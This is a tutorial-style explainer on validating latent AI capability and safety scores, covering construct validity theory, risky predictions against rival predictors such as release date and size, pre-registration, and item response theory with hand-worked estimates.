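# Validating a latent AI capability or safety score against independent predictions

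## What a latent score is and what it takes to validate one

A latent score is a number for a property that nobody can observe directly, called a construct. Psychologists have produced such scores for more than a century, the best known being IQ, and researchers who test AI models have recently adopted their methods. In AI, the construct may be a capability, such as reasoning, or a safety property, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers estimate the score from a model's results on a set of questions or tasks, called items. A set of items together with a rule for marking them is a benchmark. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks to place models on a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

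Validating a latent score means finding out whether it measures the construct it is named after. Because the construct can't be observed directly, researchers mostly do this by testing predictions. They fit the score using one set of results, the calibration data, and then check whether it predicts some outcome, the criterion, in held-out data that they didn't use at any step of the fitting. Test theorists have argued since the 1950s about how much a successful prediction proves.

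### Five models and six items

The claim that a model can reason covers an open-ended range of problems, most of which nobody has written yet. A benchmark contains only a sample of them, and the sample can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on those problems would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers, where such models struggle. Similarly, the claim that a model tends to refuse harmful requests covers requests that users will think up next year, but a tester can try only some of today's.

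Suppose five models, A to E, attempt six multi-step word problems. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The right-hand column ranks the models, but that doesn't show that it measures anything. Truong and Koyejo (2025) raise the same doubt in *AI Measurement Science* about a table of 100 models and 1,000 questions. They argue that such a table yields scores, but that measurement also needs a principled link between the numbers and an underlying property. They compare this to a thermometer, where the height of the mercury is a score that people trust as a temperature because they understand how mercury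 expands with heat. There is no comparable understanding yet of model E's score of 5, which might reflect reasoning, skill at reading the question, or familiarity with similar problems from the training data. The tie between models C and D is also hard to interpret, because each scored 3 but item 2 is the only one they both solved. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and item difficulty together, gives a more careful number than the raw count, but it cannot by itself establish what that number measures.

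A safety score can be calculated the same way, with six harmful requests in place of the word problems and a 1 marking a refusal. The score is harder to interpret, though, because the right response to a request depends on its context and on people's values. For that reason, *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety evaluation out of its proposed framework for testing both people and AI models, and says that it needs separate treatment.

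### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a score repeats. A tester can check it by running the five models again, or giving them six more problems of the same kind, and comparing the scores. Validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, ranking models by the length of their names would give the same order every time, but it wouldn't measure their capability or safety.

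Truong and Koyejo point out that people vary from one sitting of a test to the next, whereas a model run at temperature zero, a setting that removes the randomness from its choice of words, often gives identical answers every time. Agreement between two such runs is little evidence of how the model would answer other items, or the same items worded differently.

A test can also reach high reliability with very few items. Truong and colleagues report that on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, a procedure that chooses each item based on earlier answers reached 95% reliability after about 31 items, while 50 randomly drawn items fell short. This greatly reduces the work of testing many models, but it has no bearing on validity. If the full benchmark omits some kind of harm, the selected items will too.

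The same team estimates that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, are defective. Some have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key, and in one case the marking rule accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Such errors recur identically on every run, so repeating the test doesn't reveal them. The team reports that after it removed the defective items, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among eleven models, and its accuracy went from 80.9% to 94.6%. But dropping 8.8% of the items can raise a score of 80.9% to 88.7% at most, which would have put the model seventh, so either something besides the removal changed or the figures are wrong. The finding that items are defective is therefore more reliable than the new ranking.

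### Three accounts of validity

Suppose a researcher fixes the five scores in the table and predicts that the models will rank in the same order, E first and A last, on scheduling tasks that are new to all of them. If the prediction comes true, what the researcher can conclude depends on what validity is, and there are three main accounts of that.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) after serving on a committee that had to decide what test publishers should investigate before selling a test. The familiar method was to correlate the test with a criterion. That suits an employer, who may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks as long as the block test predicts something useful. It doesn't work for traits like anxiety or rigidity, because every available criterion is itself questionable. A psychiatrist's rating of a patient's rigidity, for example,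 may be no better a measure of rigidity than the test is.

Their solution was to define a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a system of laws that tie the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to observable things. The researcher derives predictions from the network and checks them. In their invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or, equally, academic ambition. Further studies then find that the scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition explanation less plausible.

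Successful predictions are much stronger evidence for a score's interpretation when they are varied. Cronbach and Meehl describe a personality scale built on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on it, as did professional actors and the high-school students whom classmates judged least responsible. No single criterion covers all of these groups, yet a clinician who knew the scale would have guessed each result. Such varied successes are hard to explain unless the interpretation of the scale is roughly right.

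On this account, the scheduling result lends some support to several assumptions together: that the word problems draw on reasoning, that scheduling does too, and that someone marked the schedules correctly. Another success with word problems would add little, but a success at finding bugs in software would add more because it depends on a different part of the network. If the prediction had failed, the researcher would have known only that at least one of these assumptions was wrong. The test might not measure reasoning, the theory linking reasoning to scheduling might be wrong, or the experiment might have been poor. Cronbach and Meehl allow the researcher to revise the theory after such a failure, provided the revised version is tested on new data. Even after many successes, they consider the construct "at best adopted" rather than proven.

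They also allowed that a score can become more trusted than the criterion first used to validate it. Psychologists at first valued the Binet intelligence scale because it tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. Once other evidence supported the scale, if teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists looked for an explanation in the teachers or the child's study habits.

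Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that this tradition had made a simple question complicated. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Whether a test meets this definition doesn't depend on what evidence anyone has. If general reasoning ability doesn't exist, for example, no test measures it, even one whose scores predict other outcomes well.

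Borsboom's thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, sets out the same view at length and draws some unorthodox conclusions, including that a test is either valid or not and that validity is separate from reliability. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A reliability of 0.64, for example, limits the correlation to 0.8. Textbooks often treat this limit as a ceiling on validity. Borsboom rejects that inference because what an instrument measures is a separate question from how well it measures it. A thermometer with a jittering needle still responds to temperature.

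On the causal account, the scheduling result is evidence but not proof, because something other than reasoning could have put the five models in the same order twice. E may simply be the largest model and trained on the most text, including worked solutions to both word problems and scheduling puzzles. Or reasoning may be a loose collection of skills that reinforce one another. Truong and Koyejo describe statistical models of that sort, in which correct answers are linked directly rather than through a common cause, and they concede that data often cannot distinguish these from common-cause models. The causal account therefore specifies exactly what has to be true but gives limited help in finding out whether it is. Two things make this less of a problem. Borsboom's claim is about differences between test-takers, so it does not require a distinct reasoning faculty inside each model. Developers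 can also test a causal claim by retraining a model and watching which scores change, which is more than a psychologist can do with a person.

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, treats validity as a property of the proposed interpretation or use of a score. Whoever proposes it should lay out every step from the answers to the conclusion, with the assumptions behind each. A critic then asks whether the argument is coherent and the assumptions are plausible. Bolder conclusions need more support. Kane's method builds on Cronbach and Meehl's earlier statement that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

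The table could be used in three ways. Someone might expect E to do well on further word problems, which requires only that the six items fairly represent such problems. A company might buy E to draw up staff rosters. The scheduling result supports this use, provided that the company's rosters resemble the test. A safety team might conclude from A's single point that A is too weak to be dangerous. The scheduling result gives almost no support for this conclusion, because the team needs evidence that models with low scores on such problems are also unable to do harm. Bean and colleagues reason similarly about GSM8K. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to a claim about logical reasoning.

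Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this puts two incompatible concerns under the word "validity", the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. The objection has force, because E's score could measure reasoning well and still be a bad reason to buy E if the product costs too much or fails in ways unrelated to reasoning. Still, the disagreement has a limited effect on practical work, since all three accounts allow much the same experiments and differ mostly over what a researcher may claim from the results.

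### What rests on these scores

Capability indices and safety scores inform decisions about releasing and buying models, as well as reports on the risks that models pose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has used a capability index in its own work. A misread or outdated score can therefore do harm beyond the leaderboard. Truong and colleagues tracked successive versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on a safety benchmark during 2023. Its estimated safety ability rose from −0.63 in January to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 with the November version. Anyone who relied on the June figure for the November version would have greatly overestimated its score. The scores don't establish whether the model had also become more dangerous or had only changed how it answered that benchmark's prompts, which is a question of validity.

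*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al.) reports the largest audit so far of how often benchmark makers address such questions. The audit began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a small language model screened out many more, and 29 expert reviewers read the rest and kept 445 that each introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Only 53.4% of the 445 presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

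These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The audit also doesn't cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, or the surge of new tests in 2025 and 2026.

If anything, the 53.4% overstates how much evidence the field offers. The reviewers counted a paper as offering evidence if it used real-world tasks or suggested that its design captured what users want, and neither is a prediction that could have turned out false. Comparisons with something outside the benchmark were rarer, with 35.2% of the papers comparing their results to other benchmarks for similar constructs and 31.2% to a more realistic setting.

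## Choose predictions that the score could fail

To test the claim that a score measures reasoning, a researcher first has to work out which results, not yet seen, would count against it. For example, if the word-problem score in the table of five models measures multi-step reasoning, three predictions follow, and any of them could turn out false. Models with high scores should do well at scheduling, which takes many steps. The score should be a poorer guide to how well models recall isolated facts, which takes few. The gap between models E and A should also grow as tasks need more steps.

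Some predictions are much more informative than others. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, held that a prediction puts a theory at risk only if the outcome would be improbable without the theory. In terms of probability, a success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

P(success if the claim is true) ÷ P(success if the claim is false)

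Suppose a prediction would come true nine times in ten if the claim were true and one time in ten if the claim were false. A success then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by nine. If the prediction would come true nine times in ten either way, a success leaves those odds unchanged. Most of the effort in choosing a prediction therefore goes into finding one that would probably fail if the claim were false.

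### A ladder of independence

One way to do that is to predict results that have less in common with the calibration data. The table lists six kinds of prediction, starting with the least independent.

| What is new | Example for the word-problem score | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld answers in a known table of results | Hide model D's answer to item 3 and predict it | The results follow a regular pattern |
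| New items from a known benchmark | Six more word problems from the same source | The original items fairly represent that benchmark |
| A benchmark left out entirely | Scheduling tasks | The score carries over to other content |
| Models from developers not used in fitting | Scheduling results for another company's models | The pattern is not peculiar to a few developers' methods |
| Models released after the fit | Scheduling results for next year's models | The pattern survives changes in how developers build models |
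| Outcomes of another kind | Managers' ratings of real staff rosters, or recorded incidents | The score is informative about use outside tests |

Withheld answers are easy to predict because the table still holds much related information. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They hid half of a model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the table, with a median error of about 4.6 points. This method could save developers from running many tests. But its accuracy is weak evidence about what the benchmarks measure, because any regularity in the table would produce it, including one that comes from model size or shared training data.

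Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, argue that a score for general ability should be judged by how well it predicts performance on unseen tasks. They gave 109,564 items to 65 models and tried to predict each model's results on new items from tasks it had already attempted and on tasks it had not. Their method used a model's answers to only 16 items to predict its results on 112 held-out tasks, with a mean error below 7%.

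Those tasks were new only to the model under test. The 55 models used for fitting had answered them, so the researchers already had estimates of each item's difficulty. The result is therefore closer to predicting withheld answers than to predicting performance on a benchmark left out of the fitting. The difficulty of such a benchmark is unknown, so a score can predict how models will rank on it but not what percentage each will get. Krumdick and colleagues also chose their test models at random from a pool of models built by 26 organisations, so a test model could be closely related to one used for fitting.

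Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted scores for 27 later models, each from a table that predated the model and five of the model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points, hardly worse than before. However, they made these predictions after the models came out, and forecasts published beforehand would be stronger evidence.

All of these studies predict test results from other test results. Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard in *One Capability or Many?* and acknowledged that such work does not show whether scores predict professional work that people assess independently. Only the last row of the table addresses that question.

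The six rows are not a strict ranking. If a model released next year is tested on the same six word problems, only the model is new. The most convincing predictions combine several kinds of novelty, such as predicting how later models from another developer will perform on scheduling tasks.

### Why a positive correlation is weak evidence

The most common prediction in validation is that two things will correlate positively. Meehl's *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) showed how little this can prove. Meehl imagined pairing psychological theories with experiments at random. Two groups almost never have exactly the same average on anything, so nearly every experiment has a true difference in one direction or the other. A theory with no merit would therefore predict the right direction about half the time.

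More precise measurement makes this problem worse, because researchers then detect even tiny differences and the worthless theory's success rate rises towards one half. In physics, by contrast, a theory usually predicts a particular value, so more precise measurement makes a lucky success less likely. Meehl compared the psychologist to a forecaster who correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

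Meehl later gave the name "crud factor" to the tendency of everything to correlate with everything else. He and David Lykken had cross-tabulated 15 variables, such as birth order, religious preference and leisure activities, from a questionnaire that 57,000 Minnesota high-school seniors answered in 1966. All 105 pairs of variables showed a statistically significant relationship, meaning one too strong to attribute to chance in sampling.

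Meehl also calculated how this affects a typical study. Suppose the average correlation in a field is 0.30, and a researcher splits people into a high and a low group on one variable. The two groups will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations on that variable, and so by about 0.48 (0.30 × 1.6) on the other. With 37 people in each group, the researcher has about a 64% chance of finding a significant difference. If the predicted direction was a pure guess, the chance of an apparent success is half that, about one in three, rather than the one in twenty that researchers usually assume.

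The problem is worse for AI models, because even the direction of a correlation is rarely in doubt. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with a single component that roughly tracks general capability, so almost any capability score will predict almost any other. The mean correlation between benchmarks on the leaderboard that Zhu studied was 0.79. At that level, a random sample of five models would show a positive correlation about 97% of the time. Even if the claim being tested guaranteed a positive correlation, finding one would multiply the odds in the claim's favour by only 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03.

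Under these conditions, predicting a weak correlation can be riskier than predicting a strong one. If the word-problem score predicts scheduling much better than it predicts factual recall, general capability alone does not easily explain the difference.

### A size, a pass mark and a rival

The simplest improvement is to state how large the effect should be. Meehl describes a theorist who can't give an exact correlation but says it should be at least 0.35, and that anything lower would count against the theory. Predicting an order can also make a prediction harder to pass by chance. The word-problem score predicts that E will beat C and D, which will both beat B, which will beat A. If the five models finished in random order, this prediction would have a 1 in 60 chance of being correct.

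The researcher also has to set the pass mark before seeing the results. Zhu did so in a plan deposited before collecting the data. One of Zhu's predictions was that adjusting all twelve benchmarks for release date would weaken the leading factor, the statistical dimension that accounted for most of their shared variation. To pass, the factor's share had to fall by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9, from 74.5% to 59.6%, and Zhu reported the prediction as not met.

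That was honest, but the data were too imprecise to show whether the prediction was right. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which included both no effect and twice the predicted one. Whether the prediction passed also depended on what counted as a model. Zhu had treated each setting of a model as a separate case, and with one case per model the drop was 24.1 points. Another of Zhu's predictions passed with linear methods and failed with methods based on decision trees, and the plan did not specify which to use. A good plan therefore specifies the unit of analysis and the method as well as the pass mark.

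A test of a prediction also needs enough data to detect a true effect. Meehl compared using a study with a 60% chance of doing so to a chemist using test papers from a jar in which 40% give the wrong answer.

A simpler explanation can account for a successful prediction, even one with a stated size and a fixed pass mark. If developers released the five models in order from A to E, release date gives the same prediction as the word-problem score, and even a perfect result can't distinguish between them. The score therefore needs to predict better than a simpler alternative such as release date.

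In psychology, a test's incremental validity is the predictive power it adds to simpler information. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the idea to a 1963 paper by Lee Sechrest. Sechrest argued that a test meant for practical use should do more than beat chance. It should improve on what a psychologist already knows from a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, and ideally on cheaper tests too. Hunsley and Meyer also cite later textbooks' warning that even a valid test may add very little when an outcome is very rare. A valid AI score may therefore add little to predictions of recorded incidents if those incidents are very rare.

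For AI models, four rivals are cheap enough to try first.

**Release date.** *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.944 between release date and success on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Ignoring ties, the newer model did better in about 97% of pairs. The correlation was 0.414 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, and 0.067 on HealthBench, a medical one, where the newer model did better in only about 53% of pairs. Release date is therefore a much harder baseline for a score to beat on the cybersecurity challenges than on HealthBench.

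**Parameter count** is the usual measure of a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that, among models with published weights, size accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, but 52% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Many companies keep their models' sizes secret, which makes this rival predictor unreliable. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), where people graded answers about literature and language, size correlated 0.56 with quality across 17 models, but three of the sizes were estimates, and the correlation was not significant among the 14 models with disclosed sizes.

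**Training compute** is the amount of calculation that went into training a model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) starts from an established pattern: the logarithm of a model's error falls linearly as the logarithm of compute rises. Compute combines model size with the amount of training data, so it should be a better rival to the score than size alone, but it is harder to find out. The researchers had to collect figures for training data by hand, and they left out models that reason at length before answering because they had no record of the compute used at that stage.

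**A plain average of other scores** is often the hardest baseline to beat. Zhu predicted models' results on four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work, each from the eleven other benchmarks on the leaderboard. Release timing and scale accounted for 45.9% of the variation, a plain average for 77.1%, and a set of three factors for 80.8%. The leading factor alone accounted for 11.0%. Using it as the baseline would have made the three factors' reduction in squared error look nearly 20 times as large as it was against the plain average.

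### An example: translated benchmarks

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, October 2026) is an example of a test against rivals. Developers often test a model's ability in a language such as Estonian by machine-translating MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. The study tested whether the translated scores predict results on tests written in the target language, using 29 models and seven such tests in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian.

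Strong models tend to do well on everything, so agreement between two rankings would not settle the question. For each test, the team fitted two regression models:

- Baseline: native score predicted from model size and language proficiency
- Extended: native score predicted from model size, language proficiency and translated MMLU score

They used the logarithm of the parameter count for size and a reading comprehension test in the same language for proficiency. The difference between the two models in R², the share of variation explained, is what the translated score adds. R² can't fall when a predictor enters a regression, so a positive difference proves nothing by itself, and the team applied one rule to all seven tests. It called an effect robust if it met three conditions:

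- the improvement was statistically significant;
- the 95% interval for the translated score's coefficient excluded zero;
- the effect stayed positive and significant each time the team left out one of 17 model families.

An effect counted as marginal if it was significant overall but failed one of the other conditions, and as null if it was not significant and its interval included zero.

| Native test | Rank agreement with translated MMLU | Added R² | Verdict |
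|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish entrance and licensing exams) | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian exams) | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian general knowledge) | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian school exams) | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian exams) | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest (Danish citizenship exams) | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
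| SwedishFacts (Swedish people and events) | 0.51 | 0.035 | Null |

The Danish result shows why the score needs to be compared with rival predictors. Despite a high rank agreement of 0.82, the translated score added less than one percentage point to what size and language proficiency already explained.

The added R² is also hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on how much variation the rivals leave unexplained. On the Estonian school exams, the rivals already explained 95.4% of the variation, so an increase of 0.024 was about half of what remained. The increase on SwedishFacts was larger, at 0.035, but its p-value of 0.242 implies that about 60% of the variation was still unexplained, so the increase could easily be chance.

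Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translated MMLU works best when the native test covers similar school or university subjects, and less well when the native test depends on local knowledge. SwedishFacts fits that pattern, but it was also the only test without multiple-choice answers, so they can't tell whether the content or the format caused the null result.

The rival predictors, model size and reading comprehension, are both imperfect measures of general capability, so the translated score might have improved the predictions only because it was a better measure of it. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In their simulation of 120 days, controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between the two.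 When they controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat instead, ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

A larger sample makes the error more likely, because the analysis has more power to detect the leftover link. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that allow for measurement error in the rival. Another precaution is to add a stronger rival, as Thellmann and colleagues did by including each model's score on the original English MMLU. The translated score still contributed significantly on six of the seven tests, which makes general capability a less likely explanation for those results.

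### Writing the prediction down

Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust the prediction to fit them. The plan below is for the word-problem score. Five models are too few to separate the score from its rivals, so the researcher adds twenty more. The most useful comparisons are between pairs of models that the score and a rival rank in opposite orders, because only one order can be right. The numbers are illustrative.

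| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The word-problem score measures multi-step reasoning |
| Score | Number correct on the six items, with the wording and marking rule now fixed |
| What is new | Scheduling tasks, and twenty models from developers that did not build A to E |
| Criterion | Share of 100 scheduling tasks solved, as checked by a program |
| Predicted size | A rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and criterion |
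| Predicted contrast | A correlation with factual recall at least 0.2 lower than the one with scheduling |
| Rivals | Release date, parameter count, training compute and the average of five other benchmarks |
| Pass mark against each rival | Where the two disagree about a pair of models, the score is right at least two-thirds of the time, and the 95% interval stays above one half |
| Method | Each model counts once, at its default setting; intervals come from resampling models |
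| Inconclusive result | Fewer than 30 such pairs, or an interval that includes both one half and two-thirds |
| Meaning of a failure | If the score loses only to the plain average, it may track general capability and not reasoning in particular |
| Changes to the plan | The researcher reports each one beside the verdict under the original plan |

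## Fit the score on the calibration data

The plan above scores each model by the number of word problems it gets right. This count works only if every model attempts the same items, and it gives every item the same weight, even those that barely separate strong models from weak ones. IRT handles both problems by modelling the chance of success on each item separately.

The calibration data form a table with one row per model and one column per item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists the sizes of many such tables, including 48 models by 12,257 questions for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 134 by 500 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. A researcher has to decide what a row stands for before fitting the score. In tests of agents, a row is usually a model plus its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts, so the ability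 estimate applies to the combination.

The researcher also needs to know why cells are empty. The table for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, is 88.8% full because older models attempted earlier and smaller sets of problems. Raw percentages would therefore compare models on different problems. The gaps are also not random, because newer models tend to be more capable.

### One or two numbers per item

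The one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability (θ) and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher, 27% if it is one unit lower, and 95% if it is three units higher. In a refusal test, θ is the tendency to refuse.

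The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination a for each item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A model one unit above an item's difficulty has a 55% chance of success if the discrimination is 0.2, 73% if it is 1 and 88% if it is 2. Some researchers put an extra constant in the exponent. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) multiplies a by 1.702, so a discrimination of 1 in its results corresponds to 1.702 in the formula above.

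The choice between the two formulas can change the ranking. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains that under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers holds all the information about ability, so models with equal counts on the same items get equal estimates. Under the 2PL, the estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items a model got right, which can break the earlier tie between models C and D. D ranks higher if items 4 and 5, which it solved, have a higher combined discrimination than items 1 and 3, which C solved.

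Takayama and Shimizu saw this effect in results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On its government and politics questions, models with similar average results received different ability estimates. The differences followed model families, and many models derived from Mistral's formed a separate band.

Evidence from AI tests mostly favours the 2PL. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted both versions to eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. A three-parameter version, which adds a floor for lucky guesses, improved a common measure of fit on only one benchmark. But these benchmarks mark free-text replies, and the floor matters more on a four-option exam, where guessing alone earns 25%.

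One argument for the simpler Rasch model is that it keeps the order of the items from easy to hard the same for every test-taker. Under the 2PL, an item with low discrimination can be easier than another item for weak test-takers and harder for strong ones. Some measurement theorists therefore prefer to discard items that don't fit the Rasch model rather than add a parameter to accommodate them.

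Both formulas assume local independence, meaning that among models of equal ability, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Items that share a reading passage or a prompt template often violate this assumption. The formulas then treat ten questions about one passage as ten separate pieces of evidence, which makes the ability estimate look more precise than it is.

### An ability estimate by hand

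Suppose three items have discrimination 1 and difficulties −1, 0 and 1, all known from earlier models. A new model passes the first two and fails the third. If its ability is θ, the probability of that pattern is

L(θ) = P₁ × P₂ × (1 − P₃)

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are its chances of passing each item. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes L largest. With all discriminations equal to 1, calculus reduces this to a simple condition: the expected number of correct answers has to equal the actual number.

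P₁ + P₂ + P₃ = 2

The researcher can find the answer by trying values.

| Trial ability | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | Expected number correct | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 1.50 | 0.267 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 2.11 | 0.322 |
| 0.80 | 0.858 | 0.690 | 0.450 | 2.00 | 0.326 |

The estimate is therefore about 0.80. Its standard error is one over the square root of the sum of P(1 − P) across the three items. That sum is 0.12 + 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.58, so the standard error is about 1.31.

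For a new item of difficulty 0.5, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−0.30), or about 57%. That prediction is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for ability runs from −1.8 to 3.4, which gives a chance of success anywhere from 9% to 95%. The prediction also requires the new item's difficulty because, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out, IRT can't predict results on items that weren't used in the estimation.

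If the model had passed all three items, its ability would have no finite estimate, because the expected number correct approaches 3 as ability rises but never reaches it. The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about which abilities are plausible before seeing any answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With that prior, the model's estimated ability would be 0.93.

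In the original example, the same prior also lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.30 and the predicted chance of success on the new item from 57% to 45%. With several hundred items, the prior would have almost no effect, but on a short test it can determine whether a prediction passes. A pre-registered plan should therefore state the prior.

### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

Add 10 to every ability and difficulty in the example. The model's ability becomes 10.80 and the new item's difficulty 10.5. The gap is still 0.30 and the predicted chance of success is still 57%. The same holds for any constant c:

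a[(θ + c) − (b + c)] = a(θ − b)

The unit is just as arbitrary. Multiply every ability and difficulty by 100 and divide every discrimination by 100, and the model has ability 80, the item has difficulty 50, and the exponent is 0.01 × 30, which is again 0.30. In general, for any positive k:

(a/k)(kθ − kb) = a(θ − b)

These scales all give identical predictions, so data can't distinguish them and the researcher has to pick one. A common choice sets the average ability in some reference group of models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Another fixes the difficulty and discrimination of a chosen item or benchmark. A prior on ability also sets the scale, and anyone who later changes the zero or the unit has to transform the prior along with the abilities.

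A model with a score of 2 is not twice as capable as a model with a score of 1, because the scale's zero is arbitrary and adding 10 to both scores would make them 12 and 11. If model A leads B by twice as much as C leads D, that stays true on every version of the scale, although equal gaps may not represent equal amounts of ability. Scores from two separate fits are not comparable until the researcher links them through models or items that appear in both. If the zero is the average of all models in the table, adding strong new models lowers every old model's score even though the old models haven't changed.

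### Estimating the items

The hand-worked example took the item difficulties as known. In practice the researcher estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations from the same table. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, describe the usual method, which is to choose the values that minimise

−Σ [Y log P + (1 − Y) log(1 − P)]

Here Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, P is the predicted probability of a correct answer, and the sum runs over every cell in the table. Confident wrong predictions add the most to the total.

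Takayama and Shimizu find the minimum by updating the abilities with the item parameters held fixed, then updating the item parameters with the abilities held fixed. They then reset the zero and unit of the scale, and repeat these steps until the values settle. This can stop at a solution that is not the best one, so running it from several starting points is sensible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use marginal maximum likelihood, which first estimates the item parameters by averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, and then scores each model.

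In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, and the error in abilities with the square root of the number of items. Halving the error in an item's difficulty therefore takes four times as many models. This is a problem for AI evaluation, which has many questions but few models. With 48 models and 12,257 questions, the 2PL has two parameters per question, or 24,514 in total, and 48 answers from which to estimate each pair. Asking the same models again reduces the noise in their answers but doesn't increase the number of models.

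Difficulty is especially hard to estimate for an item with low discrimination. A change of one percentage point in the success rate near 50% moves the estimated difficulty by about 0.04 when discrimination is 1, but by about 0.8 when discrimination is 0.05. Such items are common in some subjects. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each MMLU subject separately, using 6,544 model entries, and estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions.

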